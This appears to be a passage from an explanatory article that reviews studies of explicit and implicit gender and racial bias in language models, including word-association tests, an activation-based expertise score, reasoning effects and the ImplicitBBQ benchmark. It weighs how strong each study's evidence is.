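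One would expect this pattern if preference training taught a model to reject stereotyped statements without changing the underlying association. But without a baseline, a level score is hard to interpret, since a small model that often picked names at random would also have one. The researchers describe the trend for bias in general, not for gender specifically. They also used only one dataset, while commercial developers combine several kinds of training.

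They also found that as base models grew and learned from more text, explicit bias fell and implicit bias rose. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, endorsed only about 3% of the stereotyped statements but gave stereotyped answers in about 72% of the indirect trials. A large gap between the two can therefore exist before preference training. Some base models, such as OLMo 3, have already learned from instructions and example answers, but it would still be wrong to attribute the whole gap to later fine-tuning.

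### A case where implicit bias rose

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B. They studied race, not gender. In the indirect prompts, they asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". In the direct prompts, they asked how strongly it agreed that "black" is related to one and "white" to the other.

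| Stereotyped answers | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Neutral point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Indirect prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Sun and colleagues propose an explanation based on the double meaning of "black" and "white". In a list of words, the fine-tuned model seems to treat them as colours. Its safeguards respond to race, so they don't take effect, and the model draws on the negative associations of the colour black. When the prompt made clear that the words meant colours, the share of stereotyped answers was almost the same, at 93.6%. When names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake" replaced the colour words, the share fell to 38.5%, which is below the neutral point.

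Measurements inside the smaller Llama 3 8B support this explanation. The researchers copied the model's internal activity for "black" and "white" from the word-pairing prompts into a question about whether a blank referred to race or colour. The answer shifted towards colour when the activity came from the fine-tuned model, but leaned slightly towards race when it came from the base model. To make the fine-tuned model more likely to recognise race, the researchers then trained it on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms. Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.4%.

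When a model interprets "black" as a colour, its output arguably doesn't reflect an association with Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial, whatever produced it. That standard is reasonable for judging harm to readers, but less useful for measuring what the model associates with people.

This mechanism doesn't easily explain gender bias. "Ben" and "Julia" have no common second meaning that would keep the model from recognising them as a man's and a woman's name. Using names associated with race removed the stereotype in Sun and colleagues' test, yet Bai and colleagues found clear gender stereotypes with ordinary first names. Safeguards may instead react less to a woman's name next to "wedding" than to a Black man's name next to "revolver", but neither study tested this.

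### Measuring a model's estimate of a person

Word lists still rely on what a model writes. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for bias in the model's internal activity. At each stage of processing, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers for sentences from experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and for sentences from beginners. They then averaged the numbers for each group and subtracted the beginner average from the expert average. The result is a direction, $\mathbf{e}$, that points from beginner to expert.

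To estimate how expert a user appears to the model, they take the numbers $\mathbf{h}$ at the end of the user's message and calculate

$$E = \mathbf{h}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{e}}{\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert}$$

A higher $E$ means that the message lies further in the expert direction. Two messages might ask how to reverse a linked list, a common programming exercise, with one adding "I'm a woman" and the other "I'm a man". If $E$ differs between them, gender has affected the estimate.

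A direction like this could be a coincidence with no effect on the model's output, so the researchers also changed the activity directly. Adding $\mathbf{e}$ made the answers harder to read, and subtracting it made them simpler. In a hiring task, Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, recommended 49.6% of applicants normally, 74.6% with the direction added and 24.8% with it subtracted. The score therefore reflects something that affects the model's behaviour.

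The evidence for a hidden gender bias is much weaker. The main text calls race and gender effects latent, meaning they appear in the internal score but not in the answers. But the caption to the main results reports no significant differences for gender or race in either the scores or the reading level of the answers. An appendix reports gender differences that vary by profession and model. However, 20 professions and three models make 60 comparisons, and about three would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

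The hiring task also showed no significant gender difference. Fuentes and Mueller gave each model 111 CVs and changed only the names. Gemma 2 9B recommended 78.4% of both Black women and Black men, 76.6% of white women and 80.2% of white men, and these differences are well within the margin of error. The internal expertise scores didn't differ significantly either.

So the method is a workable way to look for bias that the output doesn't show, but the study doesn't establish that these models are generally biased against women. Some differences favored women. When the prompt combined race and gender, Gemma 2 9B gave Black and Hispanic women higher expertise scores than white men.

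### Forced choices and ordinary use

The word list has no third option, so a model with a very slight preference can look extremely biased. This is most likely when the program always picks the most probable word, as it did in the tests by Zhao, Sun and their colleagues. Earlier answers in a list also affect later ones, because they become part of the text that the model continues. A score of 1 therefore shows that a preference is consistent, but not that it is strong.

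Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, used a test that lets the model avoid choosing a gender. A prompt might describe someone who walked past a flower shop and ask for the person's likely gender. Refusals and answers such as "a person" count as neutral. Across nine models, "female" made up 14.2% of the answers when the person was only walking down a street and 34.8% when something associated with women was nearby. On average, being near such a shop or activity had 73% of the effect of using the shop or taking part in the activity.

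This result is harder to dismiss as a product of forced choice. It also resembles what happens in image generators, where nearby objects change the gender of "a person". However, the figures pool nine models, including four base models and their fine-tuned versions, so they don't show what fine-tuning changed. The prompt also asks for a gender, which most users have no reason to do.

Short tests may not predict a model's bias in realistic tasks. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three artificial tests of gender and occupation with three longer writing tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and English exercises. Across seven fine-tuned models, the test results did not correspond to bias in the longer texts. Using the artificial tests to pick the model least biased in realistic writing worked only as often as choosing at random.

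Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, since even a correlation of 0.7 would not be statistically significant. Still, the result is a good reason not to choose a chatbot for a school or employer by its word-list score alone.

Hullman objects more broadly that a model learns so many associations that someone looking for a prompt that reveals an unwanted one will probably find it. Many associations with gender are also accurate or harmless. She expects that women in Western countries do more yoga than men, for instance, and a model that had lost this association would contain less information about the world. She suggests concentrating on tasks people are likely to use a model for, such as ranking CVs, and comparing the model with other ways of doing them.

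Bai and colleagues accept part of this argument. They don't necessarily want a model without any such associations, because it might fail to recognise a stereotype in someone else's writing. They treat the word list as a first sign that something may be wrong and that other tests are needed.

Psychologists have a similar debate about people. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) reports that psychologists once commonly read implicit scores as signs of unconscious personal attitudes, but that many now think the scores mainly reflect which things occur together in a person's surroundings. The second reading suits language models well because they learn from which words occur together. On this reading, a high score alone doesn't show that a model will treat a woman worse.

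The form of a question can matter as much as how openly it asks about bias. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, a study from the company Enkrypt AI, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on nine kinds of bias, including gender. They conclude that models avoid stereotypes in explicit tasks but repeat them in implicit ones. Yet in some of their own results, 98% of choices fitted the stereotype when models were openly asked to choose between two groups, compared with 81.5% when models completed sentences. These scores leave out refusals, which were more common for the open requests, so they cover only cases in which the safeguards had failed.

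### Step-by-step reasoning

Many current models reason by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Apsel and Jones repeated the word-list test with and without reasoning, 50 times for each stereotype. For Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, they switched reasoning on or off. For OpenAI, they compared GPT-4.1 with o3, a different model that always reasons. The table gives the average scores for the three gender stereotypes without and with reasoning.

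| Models | Career and family | Science and humanities | Power and weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → o3 | 0.99 → 0.23 | 0.64 → 0.28 | 0.58 → 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.00 → 0.03 | 0.60 → 0.10 | 0.70 → −0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.34 | 0.75 → 0.74 |

The drop is large for the first two rows and not significant for the others. Without reasoning, Claude gave nearly every career word to a man and nearly every family word to a woman. With reasoning, it divided both kinds of words almost evenly and leaned against the stereotype for words about power.

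Llama has no switch for reasoning, so Apsel and Jones added "let's think step by step" to the prompt. But the same prompt told the model not to include additional text, which left it no room to write out the steps. The nearly identical scores are therefore little evidence of whether reasoning would help Llama. The Gemini result is better evidence that reasoning doesn't always reduce bias, because the researchers used the model's built-in reasoning setting.

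Reasoning did not lower the scores for word associations unrelated to social groups. For example, "cause" is neutral but often appears near words for bad things, and the models still paired such words with negative ones. If reasoning made models rely less on learned associations in general, these scores should have fallen too. More likely, some models detect a stereotype while reasoning and respond in line with the values from their fine-tuning. The researchers leave open whether such models are less biased in general or only score lower on this task.

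### Questions with an "unknown" answer

*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) uses short stories about two people, each followed by a question about which of them has some trait. In the ambiguous version, the story doesn't provide enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". The explicit form names the groups, while the implicit form calls the people Person A and Person B and adds a cue, such as "Person A has a beard".

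The bias score is

$$(1-u)(2s-1)$$

where $u$ is the share of "unknown" answers and $s$ the share of the remaining answers that fit the stereotype. A model that guesses often but in both directions equally scores 0. The table covers the ambiguous questions and averages six kinds of bias, including age, religion and caste as well as gender.

| Model | "Unknown" answers, explicit → implicit | Bias score, explicit → implicit |
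|---|---|---|
| Eight open-weight models, average | 87% → 27% | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% → 68% | 0.02 → 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% → 76% | 0.06 → 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% → 42% | 0.12 → 0.09 |

All eight open-weight models became clearly more biased when a cue replaced the group's name. With an irrelevant cue, such as a blue pen, these models answered "unknown" at least 93% of the time, so the cues, not the format, caused the change.

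The three closed models showed little or no gap in bias score between the two forms, but all three guessed more often in the implicit form. GPT-5-mini answered more than half of the questions it should have left open, though its guesses didn't lean much towards the stereotype. To save money, Vedula and colleagues used only 600 samples for the closed models. If these were divided evenly, there would be about 50 for each kind of bias in each form, too few to detect a moderate gender bias in any one model.

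Of the six kinds of implicit bias, gender bias had the lowest average among the open-weight models. But scores varied widely, with several models near zero, Llama 3.3 70B at 0.38 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at 0.32. Giving the models instructions to be fair and five worked examples reduced the open-weight average for gender to 0.01. A stereotype that is strong in a model's usual answers can therefore still be easy to suppress for one kind of question.

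### Hidden, reduced or merely low

Fine-tuning hides a bias if the model had the association before, still has it afterwards, and now states it less often. Showing this requires direct and indirect tests of the same model before and after fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues made such a comparison for race, though it is an unusual case because "black" and "white" have double meanings. For gender, the closest evidence comes from the preference training of two small Llama models, and it is suggestive at best.

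Tests of finished chatbots can show that a direct question fails to reveal a bias, but not which stage of training caused this. For example, when GPT-4 rejects the idea that women are bad managers and then gives Ben the management workshop, a stereotype that didn't show up in its first answer has affected its second.

When indirect scores fall as well, it is accurate to say that bias was reduced, but the claim needs to specify where. Reasoning reduced the gender bias in Claude Opus 4.1's answers to the word list. It can't have removed the association from the model, because the same model scored between 0.60 and 1.00 on the three gender stereotypes when reasoning was off. Similarly, rewriting an image generator's prompts can change who appears in the pictures without changing what the generator has learned.

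The closed models' bias on ImplicitBBQ is more accurately described as "low". Vedula and colleagues didn't test earlier versions or base models, so nobody can tell from their figures whether fine-tuning reduced the bias or how much there was to begin with. Researchers could test gender bias before and after fine-tuning by using the same statements and word lists on the OLMo 3 checkpoints from every stage.
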